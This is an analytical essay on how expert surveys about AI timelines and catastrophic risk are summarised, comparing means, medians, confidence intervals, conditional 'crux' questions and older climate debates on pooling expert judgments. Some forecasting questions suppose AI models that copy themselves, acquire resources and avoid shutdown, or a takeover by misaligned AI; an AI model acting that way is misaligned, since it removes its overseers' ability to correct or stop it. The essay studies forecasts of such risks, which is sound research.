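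The median can stay the same between survey rounds even when the distribution of answers changes. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, that ten-point drop is too large to be chance.

### A precise average of scattered opinions

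ESPAI's charts of AI timelines show the mean forecast with a 95% confidence interval. The interval measures only how much the mean would vary if the organisers repeated the survey with different researchers from the same population, so its narrowness doesn't show that the researchers agree.

The analysts estimate this with a method called the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculate the mean. After doing this many times, they report the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. For a single probability, the result is close to

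mean ± 1.96 × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. The spread of opinion affects the interval, but a large enough sample can make the interval as narrow as anyone likes.

If half of 1,300 respondents answer 1% and the other half answer 39%, the mean is 20%, with a confidence interval of about 19% to 21%. Nobody gave an answer near that interval. Surveying 130,000 people with the same split would make the interval ten times narrower without reducing the disagreement.

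ESPAI's own interval narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because the sample grew. The number of usable answers about machines doing every task rose from 461 to 1,714, which would nearly halve the width of the interval even if people disagreed as much as before. Grace and colleagues say in a caption that the larger sample explains the change and that respondents' predictions did not converge. A reader who knows the sample size can calculate the standard deviation from the interval, but the standard deviation doesn't show whether respondents fell into two camps or spread across one broad range.

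Adamczewski reanalysed the timeline answers and replaced the confidence interval with a band showing the middle half of the individual forecasts. A band holding 95% of the forecasts would have covered almost the whole chart. The median probability of machines automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 60%. By 2103 the median was 80%, and the middle half ran from 25% to 100%. Differences in question wording account for part of this width, but the band still shows disagreement much better than the confidence interval did.

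### Mean or median

Adamczewski also replaced the mean with the median, which changed the forecast considerably. The table gives the year each pooled curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The first two rows use the original method, though their dates differ slightly from the published ones. The third row combines the answers about tasks and occupations.

| Pooled forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
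| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either of the other two. Averaging the two mean curves couldn't produce this result, because the average would lie between them. The earlier date comes from using the median, which is unaffected by how extreme the most sceptical answers are. If a quarter of respondents put the chance near zero for centuries, the mean can't rise above about 75% during that time, even if everyone else is certain, but the median reaches 80% as soon as half of the respondents do.

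The opposite happens in the early years, when a minority who expect rapid automation can raise the mean while the median stays near zero. The median curve therefore starts lower and finishes higher than the mean curve, and looks more confident, although both come from the same answers. For catastrophic risk, most answers are small, so the few large ones raise the mean well above the median.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether the analyst pools the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability. He couldn't use the geometric mean of odds because too many respondents gave 0% or 100%. When he experimented with replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, he found that the arithmetic mean behaved roughly like a geometric mean of odds with forecasts below 10% raised to 10% and those above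 90% lowered to 90%. That is a heavy correction for a survey that asked half its respondents for 10% and 90% points.

### Two clusters in 2080

Adamczewski's charts of individual probabilities show the clearest sign of camps in these surveys. For the automation of all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. For 2500, a majority were nearly certain, but a minority still doubted it. Answers about the automation of all tasks are less skewed and never form two strong clusters.

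Adamczewski calls opinion about 2080 and 2100 "extremely polarised", but two clusters of probabilities can come from a single cluster of dates. Suppose experts' central dates for automation form one bell curve around 2090 with a standard deviation of 40 years, while each expert's own forecast has a standard deviation of only 10 years. If they all give a probability that automation will happen by 2090, about 37% will have dates late enough to answer less than 10%, another 37% will have dates early enough to answer more than 90%, and only a quarter will fall in between.

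With bell curves like these, the probabilities for the middle year pile up at both ends whenever the experts' dates are more spread out than each expert's own curve. If each expert's standard deviation were also 40 years, the probabilities would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The clusters are therefore good evidence that people are confident relative to how much they disagree, as LEAP's split of the variance also suggested, but they don't show that there are two schools of thought about automation.

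The question's format probably also contributed to the polarisation. On the fixed-years form, the median chance of automating every occupation within 50 years was 10%, and only about 15% of respondents gave 60% or more. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away. So the cluster near 100% in 2080, 57 years after the survey, probably comes mostly from people who received the fixed-probabilities form. Separate charts for the two forms would show how much of the polarisation remains. A chart of each person's date for a 50% chance would be a fairer test of whether respondents fall into camps than a chart of probabilities for one year.

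### Risk under slow and rapid progress

LEAP approached catastrophic risk differently in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The organisers asked for the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI, killing more than 10% of humanity, in each of two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median experts' answers:

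| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These questions separate disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about what it would do. Two experts might both answer 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one. If those were the only two possibilities, an expert who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely should put the overall risk at 3.6%, and one who thinks it is 80% likely should put it at 8.4%. A survey that asked only for the overall risk would make them appear to disagree about the danger of advanced AI.

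The organisers calculated each respondent's figure for AI's share of the risk from all causes, then took the median. The median was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress.

The headline claim that rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe about five times as likely uses the other order. It divides one median by another (10% by 2%), so it doesn't describe what the typical expert believes about the effect of rapid progress. Three invented experts show how far apart the two calculations can be:

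| | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 50 times |
| Expert 2 | 2% | 40% | 20 times |
| Expert 3 | 8% | 10% | 1.25 times |
| Median of the column | 2% | 10% | 20 times |

Here the ratio of the medians is 5, but the median expert expects a twentyfold increase. The organisers could calculate the real figure the same way they calculated the shares, except for respondents who answered 0% for slow progress.

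Dividing each person's estimate of AI risk by their estimate of total risk also has the drawback of hiding how large they think the risk is. An expert who gives AI 0.2% out of a total of 0.3% and one who gives it 40% out of 60% both attribute two-thirds of the risk to AI. A panel could therefore agree on that share even if its members' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of 200.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. This disagreement seems to reflect a real difference in how respondents think the world works.

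The reasons for high and low AI shares are harder to classify. Those who gave high shares said that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others considered the main non-AI routes large risks. They may disagree about the future, or about what "directly caused by AI" means. For example, two people might expect the same AI-assisted war but disagree about whether it counts.

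The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters evidently take some AI risks seriously, although in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament they gave much lower probabilities of extinction than AI experts did.

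The published summary of the wave gives medians for the catastrophe questions, so it can't show whether the experts form camps.

### How the choice of respondents moves the answer

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Their median answer was 25% and their mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median answer to the most similar ESPAI question.

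Besides the choice of respondents, the broader question and recent progress in AI could have raised these figures. The summit question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI, and AI had advanced for more than two years since ESPAI. The wording also caused some of the spread in answers. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely. Another said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

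Even so, the sample had a strong selection bias. People rarely build a career around a risk they consider negligible, and the summit's organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards people who take these risks seriously. One critic added that the invitations favoured a particular set of views within the field.

An even more self-selected group gave still higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction question. Before the event, the mean was 50.5% and the median answer fell in the 40–60% range. Besides self-selection, the paper lists several possible reasons for the higher answers, including that respondents chose from ranges instead of giving their own numbers and that the question added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded.

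Simple arithmetic shows how much the mixture of respondents matters. ESPAI's question about the next 100 years had a mean of 14.4%, and the summit's mean was 34.1%. If a fraction s of a new panel came from people like the summit's respondents and the rest from people like ESPAI's, the expected mean would be

14.4% + 19.7% × s

Each additional tenth of the panel drawn from the summit would raise the mean by about two percentage points. A panel split evenly between the two groups would have a mean of about 24%. The mean would shift without anyone changing their estimate, and the confidence interval would not reflect this, because it is calculated on the assumption that the organisers sampled the right population.

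This doesn't show which group is better informed. The summit's respondents have probably thought harder about extinction, but they may have entered the field because they already found the arguments persuasive. ESPAI's respondents were also self-selected, since 15% of the researchers it reached took part. However, its organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions about risk. Only about 10% of its respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

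In the summit survey, the most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a smaller cluster at 50% and above. This does not show that respondents fall into camps, because a second cluster can easily appear by chance with 59 people and a strong preference for round numbers. Respondents who expected AI to automate most jobs sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, 95% confidence interval about −0.48 to 0.01).

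One average in the survey did hide a disagreement. The organisers asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, on a scale from −2 to +2. People who expected this level of automation by 2032 leaned towards more effort, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less, and the overall mean was close to neutral, at −0.14. The difference makes sense, since work on misaligned AI is more urgent if powerful AI is close. But the groups were small, and a different dividing year might have produced a smaller difference.

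### Worries instead of probabilities

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues argue that prediction surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science. They criticise ESPAI in particular for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In June and July 2024 they ran their own survey, inviting nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysing 4,260 responses.

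Survey respondents named the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than giving probabilities. The 3,718 written answers were each sorted into up to three categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and effects on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%. Elsewhere in the survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, while 9% said the risks are greater.

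O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a correction to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure is useful evidence about researchers' priorities, but it doesn't contradict ESPAI, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. ESPAI's respondents seem to have done this, since 86% of those asked said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

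The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. They counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true total may be lower because one answer could belong to several categories, and not everyone who worries about control is thinking of extinction.

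The complaint that prediction surveys hide the diversity of researchers' views applies more to headlines about the surveys than to the surveys themselves. ESPAI's organisers published the anonymised individual answers and charted 800 of them side by side. Asking for probabilities also shows differences that asking for a main concern misses. People who all name misuse as their main concern could put the chance of extinction anywhere from 0% to 50%.

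O'Donovan and colleagues do find a pattern where they link one answer to another. About 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who didn't) and less likely to name hype (2%, against 10%). This fits the two outlooks that Field described, but it is weak evidence that researchers fall into two camps, because about 95% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named some other worry. The survey did not define artificial general intelligence, so some of the disagreement may be about what the term means.

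O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, which is the nearest thing to a formal search for camps. Bao's team used latent profile analysis, a type of mixture model, to group the scientists by their pattern of ratings. The largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% had ambiguous views, 21% were positive, 10% were sceptical and almost nobody was indifferent. Mixture models can divide a smooth range of opinion into groups, however, and the ratings concerned AI's social effects in general, not the probability of a catastrophe. If the groups are real, the field doesn't appear to be divided between people who fear AI and people who welcome it, since the largest group does both.

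## Tracing disagreement to its causes

Two forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 40% may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about what capable AI would do. Conditional questions can separate these disputes. Each person gives the probability of some earlier event, the risk of catastrophe if that event happens, and the risk if it doesn't.

### How far one answer would close a gap

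*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the full report on the adversarial collaboration, gives an idealised example. Alice thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and Bob thinks 40%. Both would say 90% if AI sets off an economic boom by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. But Alice gives the boom a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Their whole dispute is about the boom, so by 2030 they should agree to within a percentage point. Forecasters call an event like this a crux.

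Each person's answers have to fit together:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + [1 − P(C)] × P(U if not C)

where C is the crux and U is the catastrophe. Any three of these probabilities determine the fourth, so the organisers didn't ask for the risk if the crux fails to happen. They calculated it.

Two real participants, under the aliases Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned), show a more typical result. Their crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world.

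| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Averaging the last two gaps requires a single probability for the crux. The organisers used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

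0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

This is one point less than the present gap, a fall of 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points and a fall of 5.35%. They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, and seem to have applied the resulting percentage to the gap in points. If p and q are the two people's estimates, a measure of this kind is

(p − q) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))]

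For Blake and Yael, it falls from 1.135 to an expected 1.074, a drop of 5.3%. By either calculation, the answer would narrow the 23-point gap by about one point.

The choice of probability for the crux makes more difference. The expected gap is 20.9 points with Blake's 15%, but stays at 22.7 with Yael's 31.5%. A person with consistent beliefs can't expect their own estimate to move in a known direction, so Yael's expected future estimate is still 22.9%, and Blake's hardly changes in either case. The expected narrowing therefore comes from giving some weight to Blake's doubt that testers will find the abilities. If two people agree on a crux's probability, and the same person stays more worried either way, the expected gap in points can't shrink.

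Conditional answers also don't show what people think the event would cause. New AI regulation might reduce the risk, but governments might pass it only after AI had done something alarming. Someone could therefore support the regulation and still give a higher risk if it passes. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most participants answered this way, taking into account everything the event would reveal about the world.

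### The 2022 tournament

The collaboration followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

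The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, experts gave 6% and superforecasters 1%. The groups were closer in relative terms on a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, at 20% and 9%. Four months of incentives and teamwork did little to narrow these gaps, and neither group persuaded the other much.

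The groups were also fairly close on whether advanced AI would arrive this century. The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the median expert gave 85%, though at most 15 experts answered. For 2050, the medians were about 21% and 46%. Opinion also varied within teams. One team reported that a few members expected a highly capable general system within a decade, while others pointed to 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI.

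Wording accounted for some of the apparent disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, 23 domain experts gave a median probability of 15% to "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds any earlier year's by more than 15%. When the question described such a year without the label, their median was 5% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second median couldn't be lower if the same people had answered both questions consistently. The superforecasters gave 3.8% and 3%, so the gap between the groups was 11 percentage points with the label and two without it.

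Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had greatly underestimated near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the benchmark results that occurred.

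These misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. They are weaker evidence about extinction, because the groups already broadly agreed that advanced AI would arrive by 2100. A sceptic who was relying on AI to arrive late should now be more worried, but one who thinks that killing every human is extremely difficult has learned less.

### Eight weeks of argument

The adversarial collaboration in 2023 gave participants much more time to consider a single risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, but their final medians were still far apart, at 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned participants.

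Estimates varied widely around the median in each group. The sceptics' first estimates ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, and the concerned group's from 4% to 65%. By the end, the ranges were 0.0001% to 2% and 2.4% to 55%, so the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were less than a percentage point apart.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six credited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public rather than the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Small changes are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, when scholars who had taken part in such projects were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and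 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the METR question was the best for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. If testers find the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If they don't, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. The sceptics gave the finding a 1% chance and the concerned group gave it 25%, so most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if testers don't find the abilities.

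The sceptics' low estimates limited how far any question could be expected to move them. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The shares of the disagreement that different cruxes explain can't simply be added together, because the cruxes may overlap. For example, a model that can copy itself may also be able to write better AI. The organisers didn't ask how people would react to several such events together.

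Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster's estimate would reach 5%, which would raise the median sceptic's own estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Participants could simply be deferring to people they trust, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

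The individual figures are noisy. The METR question appeared in a ten-minute and an hour-long version, with slightly different wording. The concerned group's median probability for the finding was 40% in the short version and 25% in the long one, and their estimate of the risk if testers found nothing was 12% in the short version and 23% in the long one. Choosing the best of 37 questions from so few answers also tends to overstate how good that question is. Both versions of the METR question ranked near the top, which is reassuring, and each closed between 5% and 6% of the median pair's disagreement.

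### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes: AI-caused extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
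| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The headline comparison, 40% against 30%, comes from subtracting the last row from 100%. Adding the sceptics' medians for the three periods gives 39.6% instead, close to the concerned group's 39%. The two methods give different results because each median can come from a different person.

Much of this agreement comes from the broader definition. The groups' final estimates for existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of more than 150, while their estimates for the wider set of outcomes by the same date differed by a factor of less than five. Extending the period brings the totals close together, because the sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100.

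The sceptics suggested several reasons for a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind software, and society might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The groups also disagreed when the question included disasters that some people would survive. The median probability of an AI catastrophe killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

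### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 working paper applies the same idea to economic forecasts. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues tested this with 69 economists, and also surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and in each scenario. LEAP used a similar approach for catastrophic risk under slow and rapid progress.

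For some outcomes, respondents also gave 10th and 90th percentiles, both overall and for the rapid scenario. The analysts fitted a distribution to each person's answers, pooled them and split the variance, as LEAP does. But they first separated the variance within scenarios from the variance between them, and then split each part into individual uncertainty and disagreement between people. This gives four components:

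| Share of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
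| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Economists' disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth in 2030 is about 50 times as large as their disagreement about which level will arrive. Both are much smaller than the economists' own uncertainty.

The main reason is that these economists expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2030. Disagreement over scenarios contributes roughly the variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress multiplied by the square of that one-point difference. If half the economists had given rapid progress a 10% chance and the other half 90%, that disagreement would have contributed about 0.15 to the variance, still less than half of the 0.36 that comes from disagreement about effects. The same split would matter far more among people who expect rapid AI progress to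 cause explosive growth.

The method counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about AI's effects. The analysts had no percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged the two. As a result, the analysis misclassifies economists' wide disagreement about the chance of slow progress (the middle half of answers ran from 17% to 60%). But median growth was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so classifying this disagreement correctly would shift only about 1.5% of the variance.

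Karger and colleagues add that two people could imagine different AI abilities within the same scenario, though they think this had a limited effect. The 2050 results have a larger problem because the scenarios stop in 2030, so any disagreement about AI progress between 2030 and 2050 is also counted as disagreement about AI's effects. The 2030 figures are therefore the best evidence against Cunningham's view, at least for these economists.

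The sample was far from random. The organisers contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and the economists who took part were younger, more European and less cited than those on the original list. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results. The analysts also had to drop between 11% and 21% of economists' fitted distributions, depending on the question, because the scenario and overall forecasts were inconsistent with each other.

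### Different theories, or different weights on the same theories

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a mathematical result by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people who start with identical beliefs must end up with the same estimate if they all know each other's current estimates and each other's rationality. The paper adds that real people may well not start with identical beliefs. Participants who still disagreed after eight weeks may have started with different beliefs, or may not have trusted each other's reasoning enough to adjust their estimates.

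Different starting points can also make people appear to interpret evidence differently. Suppose there are only two theories of AI. Under the dangerous theory, the risk of catastrophe is 30% and METR has a 30% chance of finding the abilities. Under the safe theory, the risk is zero and METR has a 3% chance of finding them. Within either theory, the finding does not change the risk. A hypothetical sceptic gives the dangerous theory a probability of 1 in 300, and a hypothetical concerned person gives it 5 in 6.

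| | Invented sceptic | Median sceptic | Invented concerned person | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of the finding | 3% | 1% | 25.5% | 25% |
| Risk if testers find the abilities | 1.0% | 1% | 29% | 25% |
| Risk if they don't | 0.07% | 0.1% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

These two people differ only in their initial weights, yet their invented answers are close to the real medians. The METR question therefore can't show whether the groups hold different theories or give different weights to the same ones.

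The answers to another question are better evidence that participants held different theories. The organisers asked how the risk would change if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said it would be lower, and four said it would stay the same. In the two-theory example, changing the weights can change the size of someone's reaction but never its direction. With a longer list of theories, different weights could produce reactions in both directions, but the participants' reasons also differed. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

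Both the concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed among themselves about whether rapid growth would mean lower or higher risk. Among the concerned, six said lower and five said higher. Among the sceptics, two said lower, five said higher and four said no change. Sorting people by their overall estimate would miss this disagreement, and sorting them by the two broad outlooks in Field's survey might miss it too.

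Rosenberg and colleagues also see a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and often started from the fact that humans had driven less intelligent species to extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this would be a general difference only if the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Both points are fair, because the collaboration covered only AI.

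A third reader noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's case, they left out its first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The two sides seem to have started with opposite assumptions about what happens by default, and at least one side may not have fully understood the other's assumption.

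The collaboration can show that informed people disagree for reasons like these, and that long discussion may not resolve the dispute. It can't show how common each reason is among AI researchers, because the organisers chose sceptics who had given less than 1% and looked for concerned participants likely to give more than 10%. Even if each group had been a random sample, 11 answers would give only a rough estimate of its median. The interval from the third-lowest to the third-highest answer would contain the true median about 93% of the time.

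## When to give one number, and what else a survey should publish

When experts still disagree after weeks of argument, the organisers have to decide whether to publish a pooled figure, each expert's own results, or both. Climate researchers argued over this choice long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about human extinction.

### Keith's case against combining

In the mid-1990s James Titus and Vijay Narayanan estimated how far climate change would raise sea level. Twenty climate scientists and glaciologists each gave probability distributions for the coefficients of existing models in their own field. Titus and Narayanan combined these distributions in a simulation, which gave a 50% chance of a rise above 34 centimetres by 2100 and a 1% chance of a rise above one metre.

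Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists and, instead of combining their answers, reported them side by side. Keith's *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), published in the same journal issue as the sea-level study, sets out his objections to combining.

Keith's basic objection is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. If one school of thought trains more students than another, its share of the field grows without any new evidence.

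He also distinguishes averaging parameters from averaging models. If two glaciologists use the same model, and one estimates that a glacier adds 2 millimetres a year to sea level while the other estimates 4, then 3 is a sensible compromise. But if one thinks an ice sheet is stable and the other thinks it will collapse, averaging their views gives a partial collapse, which neither of them expects.

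That doesn't rule out every way of combining rival models. A linear pool would keep both outcomes, stability and collapse, and give each a probability. But somebody has to supply those probabilities, and by Keith's first argument they can't come from counting how many experts favour each model.

Keith also distinguishes four audiences for climate analysis and thinks that few of them need one combined figure. He complains that analysts too often write as if for a "benevolent world dictator" who will weigh all the costs against all the benefits. In practice, many people make separate decisions. For example, a city planning a sea wall needs a local forecast, while a research funder needs to know what the experts disagree about. Keith therefore takes difficulty in combining opinions as a sign that analysts need a different kind of analysis rather than a better formula.

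In its uncertainty guidance, PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, lists Keith's points about head counts and models as weaknesses of expert elicitation, and adds that nobody has a good way to measure an expert's competence. PBL still prefers experts' probability distributions to single best guesses when nothing better is available, because the distributions give at least a rough idea of the uncertainty.

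### One calculation per expert

Analysts can run the whole calculation separately for each expert instead of pooling their answers. Morgan's team did this in the early 1980s for sulphur pollution from coal-fired power plants. They asked atmospheric scientists how the pollution spreads and changes, and health experts how much harm it does. The health experts disagreed so widely that it made little difference which atmospheric scientist's answers went into the calculation. Pooling the atmospheric scientists' answers would therefore have mattered little, but pooling the health experts' answers would have hidden the main source of uncertainty.

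The US Environmental Protection Agency later used the approach on a much larger scale, for deaths from airborne fine particles. Avoided deaths make up as much as 90% of the monetary benefits in the agency's analyses of air regulations, according to *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes interviews of about eight hours with each of 12 experts. The main question was how much annual adult deaths in the US would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell by one microgram per cubic metre.

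Seven experts gave a distribution that assumed fine particles do cause deaths, and separately stated how likely they thought that was. The other five included any doubt about causation in their distribution. Medians in both groups ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%, but the first group's medians leave out that doubt. Expert K, in the first group, gave a 35% chance that the particles cause deaths. That leaves a 65% chance of no effect, so the median of K's overall distribution is zero. If K's mean estimate, assuming a causal link, were 1%, the overall mean would be 0.35%.

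Industrial Economics therefore warns that readers can compare the experts directly only after applying each one's answers to the same scenario. The agency did this in its 2006 analysis of a stricter particle standard. Expert K's answers implied that the standard would prevent about 1,200 deaths a year, and Expert E's about 13,000. The estimated total benefits ranged from about $9 billion to about $75 billion a year, a factor of eight, but every expert's average estimate exceeded the annual cost of about $5.4 billion.

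A pooled result wouldn't have shown this. Industrial Economics calculated one and found that leaving out any single expert changed it by no more than 8%. With 12 experts, that is weak evidence of agreement. If the pool is an equally weighted mean, leaving out an expert who believed that fine particles were harmless would raise it by only one-eleventh, or 9%.

### Why a single figure is hard to avoid

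The decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler defend combining estimates by arguing that a single decision needs a single probability. An official who must approve or reject a rule can't follow two camps at once. If the rule is worth its cost only when the risk exceeds 10%, approving it means acting as if the risk is above 10%, even if the official never names a figure.

Like Keith, Goossens and Cooke distrust head counts. In *Expert judgement*, they argue that equal representation may produce political agreement, but that the number of experts with a given view may depend on who funds their institutes. They propose weighting experts by their scores on questions with known answers, and having all the interested parties accept the method before they see the results. Anyone who later rejects the result then has to explain what was wrong with a method they had agreed to.

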